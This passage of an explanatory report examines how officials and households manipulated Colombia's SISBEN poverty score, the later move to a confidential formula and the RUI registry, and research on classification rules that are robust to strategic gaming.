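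The recorded score also remained partly useful, whereas Hardt and colleagues write that Goodhart's law suggests a classifier exposed to public scrutiny loses its accuracy and becomes useless. If Camacho and Conover's rough estimate of the number of false scores is right, about three-quarters of the people with qualifying scores would have qualified anyway, so the score still separated many poor families from better-off ones, though much less accurately than before.

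### Whether lowering scores did harm

Officials only lowered scores, which made more people eligible. In their draft, Camacho and Conover ask whether this was necessarily bad. If the formula correctly identified the neediest, the people whose scores officials lowered received resources that could have gone to poorer families. But if those people were truly in need, the manipulation did some good and the formula was flawed.

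Many families just above the threshold of 47 were also poor, so officials may have helped some who needed the benefit. In Georgia, too, the families who responded to the threshold tended to be poorer than others with similar scores. But those families acted for themselves, while in Colombia officials could choose whom to help. A mayor looking for votes had reason to favour supporters and people he could win over, whether or not they were the poorest of those above the threshold.

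Camacho and Conover think the manipulation was probably wasteful if connections decided who benefited, as is usual under clientelism, the exchange of public benefits for political support. The records do not show who had connections, or how poor the people with falsified answers really were. The harm also depended on local budgets and, where a family with a false score took an honest family's place, on which of the two was poorer.

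## What Colombia changed afterwards, and whether the formula must be secret

In 2003 DNP began to replace the first SISBEN with a second version. According to Bottia, Cardona-Sosa and Medina (2012), in *El SISBEN como mecanismo de focalización individual del régimen subsidiado en salud*, interviewers visited the potentially poor population again with a new questionnaire. DNP kept the new formula confidential and removed income from it because that item had caused so many problems. The national authorities had left the quality of the first SISBEN to the municipalities, but they supervised the second from the start. In Bogotá, interviews stopped during the October 2003 elections so that politicians could not exploit them.

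The signs of official manipulation seem to have disappeared, at least in Bogotá. Bottia and colleagues plotted the city's scores for 2003 and 2005 and saw no pile-up at the eligibility cutoff. Scores recalculated from the recorded answers matched the recorded scores almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99 and no strange outliers. But they checked for a pile-up by eye, and Bogotá may not be typical of the municipalities where the worst fraud occurred.

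Secrecy may not deserve much of the credit either. The second SISBEN was far more generous in Bogotá, where, by Bottia and colleagues' figures, the two qualifying levels covered about 825,000 residents under the first formula and 2.65 million under the second. Many people who would once have needed a false score now qualified honestly. Because new interviews, central supervision and wider eligibility were introduced along with the confidential formula, nobody can isolate the effect of keeping it secret.

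### Lying without knowing the formula

A family can guess, without seeing the formula, that owning a refrigerator will count against it. To find out how many families acted on such guesses, Bottia and colleagues identified Bogotá households that had answered both the second SISBEN's questionnaire and a 2003 national survey of living conditions. They matched households by address, then checked the number of members and the age and sex of the couple at their head. This gave them 2,160 households, and they calculated each one's SISBEN score twice, once from each set of answers.

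Of these households, 351 had subsidised health insurance. Of those, 21% were on a lower level by their SISBEN answers than by their survey answers, and 4% were on a higher one. Bottia and colleagues treat the difference, 17%, as the share of beneficiaries who got the insurance by distorting their answers.

The researchers' own table supports a much smaller figure. Of the roughly 70 households that had moved down, 52 had only gone from level 2 to level 1. Both levels qualified for insurance, so the move could bring a larger discount on some hospital charges but did not affect the right to insurance. Only 18 households, or 5%, had moved from level 3 to a qualifying level, and six had moved the other way, a net 3%. With the first SISBEN's formula, which still mattered for enrolment during the transition, the net figure is about 5%. The matched households also differed from the rest of the city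 in most of the characteristics the researchers compared, so neither net figure necessarily holds for Bogotá as a whole.

The individual answers give a better idea of what people hid. The table counts how many of the 8,446 people in the matched households had two sets of answers that disagreed.

| Item | Reported only in the survey | Reported only to SISBEN |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | 942 | 522 |
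| Colour television | 787 | 280 |
| Washing machine | 855 | 590 |
| Toilet inside the home | 883 | 93 |
| Good-quality floor | 815 | 732 |
| Good-quality walls | 26 | 159 |

Honest mistakes should produce similar numbers in both columns, as they nearly do for floors. The gaps for televisions and refrigerators look more like concealment. The gap for toilets is even larger, although an interviewer could have checked for a toilet by looking. Bottia and colleagues suspect that some interviewers were complicit, since a refrigerator is hard to hide.

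They also conclude that better-off households gained most from misreporting. They base this on the gap between the two scores, which was larger where the head of the household had more income and schooling. Survey errors could explain part of this pattern. If the survey overstated a family's income by mistake, its survey score would also be too high, and the family would seem to have understated its means to SISBEN even if it had told the truth.

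### From household answers to government records

The third SISBEN, introduced around 2010, kept a score out of 100 but let each programme choose its own threshold, which made reaching any single score less useful to someone falsifying a file. The fourth SISBEN reintroduced income as an estimate of what a household is able to earn. DNP now produces this estimate with a model fitted to survey data, and does not publish the model. It sorts households into group A for extreme poverty, B for moderate poverty, C for people vulnerable to poverty and D for everyone else.

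DNP also began to check and supplement the interviews with other records. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it combined the third and fourth SISBEN with the payment records of existing programmes to find poor people whom none of those programmes covered. The government then used the combined database to pay an emergency cash transfer.

Matching records could also help with a weakness unrelated to cheating, which is that the score can miss a family that has just lost its income. Floors and appliances change slowly, so they are hard to fake but reveal little about such a loss. *Selección dinámica de beneficiarios de programas sociales*, an Inter-American Development Bank study, followed Colombian households before, during and after the 2020 economic crisis. It found no significant difference between updating their scores to reflect lost possessions and leaving the scores unchanged.

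The Universal Income Registry (RUI) relies much more heavily on government records. Trujillo Velásquez (2026), in *Hoy empezó en Bogotá la transición del Sisbén al Registro Universal*, reports that it matches data from 47 public bodies. Its sources include the civil registry, the tax authority and the forms on which employers and workers pay social security contributions. A DNP presentation describes a hybrid system that adds income declared by households, and lists the quality of the income sources among the problems still to solve.

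Municipal clerks could once enter false incomes, but they have no access to tax returns, so the RUI should make the fraud of the late 1990s much harder. It is less well suited to informal workers, whose earnings appear in few official records. McGee found that the first SISBEN had a similar bias against people with verifiable salaries. Using payroll data also gives people a reason to stay off the payroll.

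### The RUI's first months

The transition from SISBEN to the RUI began in Bogotá on 1 July 2026, as Trujillo Velásquez reported that day. In August DNP received more than 112,000 complaints and requests about the new classifications, according to *Gobierno aplaza la implementación del RUI hasta 2027 y mantiene el Sisbén* (Erazo Velasquez, 2026). The reclassification threatened to cut off about half of the families receiving two benefits, the cash transfer Renta Ciudadana and a refund of value-added tax. Some of those families may have been receiving money they no longer qualified for, but the government treated the changes as distortions and decided to keep using SISBEN while it adjusted the RUI.

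The published dates for the changeover conflict. In early September DNP was preparing a decree to keep SISBEN in force until 31 July 2027 and have the RUI take over in August. On 11 October, Rodríguez Sánchez's *RUI* (2026) still gave 31 October 2026 as the end of the transition. Amnesty International's *Colombia* (2026), the most recent source, published on 3 December, says the government plans to start replacing SISBEN gradually on 31 December 2027. The government may have postponed the change again after September, or the dates may refer to different stages of it.

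Journalists found some of the RUI's errors by looking up people whose finances are public. The Colombian investigative outlet Cuestión Pública checked all 286 members of Congress in September for *¿En RUIna?* (2026). The RUI classed 17 of them as vulnerable, seven as moderately poor and one as extremely poor. Another seven were in group D but still had a current SISBEN record. The headline counts all 32 as poor or vulnerable, but the RUI classed only 25 that way, or about one member in eleven.

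The member classified as extremely poor had declared almost 500 million pesos of income or receipts for the previous year, although group A, the category for extreme poverty, is meant for households with less than 260,000 pesos a month per person. The member told Cuestión Pública that the classification was wrong, and denied having applied for it or received any benefits. The results show that the records are faulty, but not that anyone gamed them, and a wealthy politician with no interest in a subsidy would have little reason to.

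The errors may also be harder to correct than a wrong answer on a SISBEN form. Cuestión Pública points out that someone would have to fix both the original database and the RUI. A poor family with a false payroll record could face the same difficulty and would have much more to lose.

### The dispute over secrecy

Colombia's history is the best argument for a secret formula. Officials' manipulation of scores became precise soon after DNP explained the formula to municipalities. An official who does not know the weights can still lower a family's score, but he has to falsify more answers to be confident of reaching the threshold, and an inspector could discover any of them. Secrecy also costs very little and takes effect at once. Following the same reasoning, Bottia and colleagues used the confidential formula in their calculations but left it out of their article.

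Secrecy is a fragile defence, because a clerk with the scoring program can get round it by trial and error. It also does not prevent households from understating what they own, as people did in Bogotá and in the Indonesian census that Banerjee and colleagues studied, where the formula was secret too. The worst arrangement is probably the one Colombia had after 1997, when municipal officials had the table of points and most families did not.

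Publishing the formula would help families who are wrongly refused benefits. If a clerk records a sewer connection that a house does not have, the family can ask for a correction if it sees the recorded answers. But without the weights, it cannot tell whether the mistake caused the refusal or whether an appeal is worth the trouble. It also cannot object to the formula itself, for example because it ignores the cost of a disability. Courts and journalists cannot assess these problems without the weights either. A public formula can also help expose fraud, because neighbours who know what counts can see that a mayor's relative should not have qualified.

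The rights organisation Fundación Karisma submitted *Comentarios al proyecto de decreto sobre el RUI* (2024) to DNP during the drafting of the RUI's rules. Amnesty International's report examines SISBEN as a barrier to social protection. Rodríguez Rincón's newspaper article about that report, *Sisbén* (2026), refers to failures that exclude millions of poor Colombians from benefits. The programmes concerned are Renta Ciudadana and Colombia Mayor, which pays a small income to older people.

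Exclusion error is the wrongful refusal of a benefit to someone it was meant for. The available measurements of it do not isolate the effect of secrecy. In Bottia and colleagues' matched sample, about 990 households belonged on the two qualifying levels according to their survey answers. SISBEN placed 71 of them, or 7%, on level 3. This figure counts only errors that arise because a household's survey answers differ from its SISBEN answers, and it would miss every poor family that the formula itself misjudges.

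Other families are missing from the register altogether. In May 2023 the fourth SISBEN listed 355,874 moderately poor and 79,207 extremely poor households in Bogotá, fewer than the 2021 poverty figures implied, according to SDP, the city's planning office. Some of the difference may reflect recovery from the pandemic. Publishing the formula would mainly help people who are registered but wrongly classified, and would do little for households that have never been interviewed.

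DNP could also keep the current formula from the public but show each family its own recorded answers and where they came from. That would be enough to correct most factual errors and would give little help to anyone trying to cheat. Independent researchers could examine the full formula, as Bottia and colleagues did, and DNP could publish the weights once it had replaced them. Families still could not check their own classifications while the formula was in use, so the basic objection to secrecy would remain.

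### A public rule that allows for gaming

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight try to make secrecy unnecessary. A standard statistical model weights each trait to best predict need in data from people who had no reason to manipulate it. Their method also accounts for how much people will change each trait once the rule is public, and chooses the weights that will predict best after those changes.

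In the simplest case, a rule pays a person β for each unit of some trait, and faking m units costs ½cm². The cost rises faster and faster, so the person stops at

m = β / c

and the designer sees x + β/c instead of the true value x. Suppose β is 4. If the trait is cheap to fake, with c equal to 2, the person adds two units and gains 8 in benefits. If c is 40, the person adds only a tenth of a unit and gains 0.4. Cutting the weight on the cheap trait from 4 to 1 reduces the gain from faking it from 8 to 0.5.

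A standard method would choose β to minimise the average squared error, (y − βx)², where y is the correct decision. The robust method instead minimises the average of (y − β(x + β/c))². If everyone had the same c, everyone would add the same amount, β/c, and the designer could subtract it. The damage comes from differences in c between people, because the designer cannot tell a person with a high true value from one who is good at faking. With many traits, c becomes a table showing how hard each trait is to change and how changing one affects the difficulty of changing another.

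Leaving income out of the second SISBEN was a cruder version of the same idea. Björkegren and colleagues point out that designers who keep some traits and drop others treat the kept traits as impossible to fake and the dropped ones as if faking them took no effort. Most traits are somewhere in between, and one that people can fake with some difficulty may still deserve a small weight.

To estimate how hard different phone habits are to manipulate, the researchers ran an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their smartphones, much as some digital lenders do to assess borrowers. The researchers then offered randomly chosen rewards for changing particular habits, such as making more calls in a week or receiving fewer text messages. A habit was easy to manipulate if a small reward changed it a lot. Outgoing texts and calls were easier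 to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier to change than calls. People found it harder to change the variation in their call lengths than the average length.

In the next stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them as a certain type, such as high earners. The researchers varied how much participants knew about the classification rule. Disclosure reduced the predictive performance of the standard rules by 23% on average. With the robust rules, the loss was about 8%. In this setting, a designer could have published a robust rule with a modest loss of accuracy.

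A welfare agency would face a harder task. Health insurance for a family is worth far more than a small bonus, so people who need it may try much harder to qualify than the participants did. The agency would also have to run experiments on lying about schooling or income, which are harder to check than the number of calls recorded by an app. And if the traits that are hard to fake are poor predictors of poverty, relying on them will exclude more poor families, even if everyone answers honestly.

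### Whether it would have stopped the officials

Björkegren and colleagues' method would probably have reduced gaming by households under the first SISBEN. It would have shifted weight from stated income and schooling towards walls and water pipes, which an interviewer could see. It would have done very little against officials with access to the files, because it depends on some traits being harder to fake than others, and a clerk can type "dirt floor" as easily as a lower income. The people who entered 45,000 identical records could have done the same under any formula, public or secret.

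Real visits to a sample of homes would have made some answers harder for officials to falsify, because an inspector can check a floor more reliably than last month's earnings. The weights would then matter again. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Niehaus and colleagues, which found that when officials are corruptible, adding more indicators of poverty can make targeting worse because eligibility becomes harder to verify. This favours a short list of visible traits over a long questionnaire, even if the questionnaire predicts poverty better in theory.

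DNP could have caught the crudest fraud without changing the formula. A routine search of the database for repeated answers or impossible daily totals would have found the 45,000 records soon after they arrived. More careful officials would have varied the answers, so DNP would still have needed to visit homes or compare the files with records that municipalities did not control.
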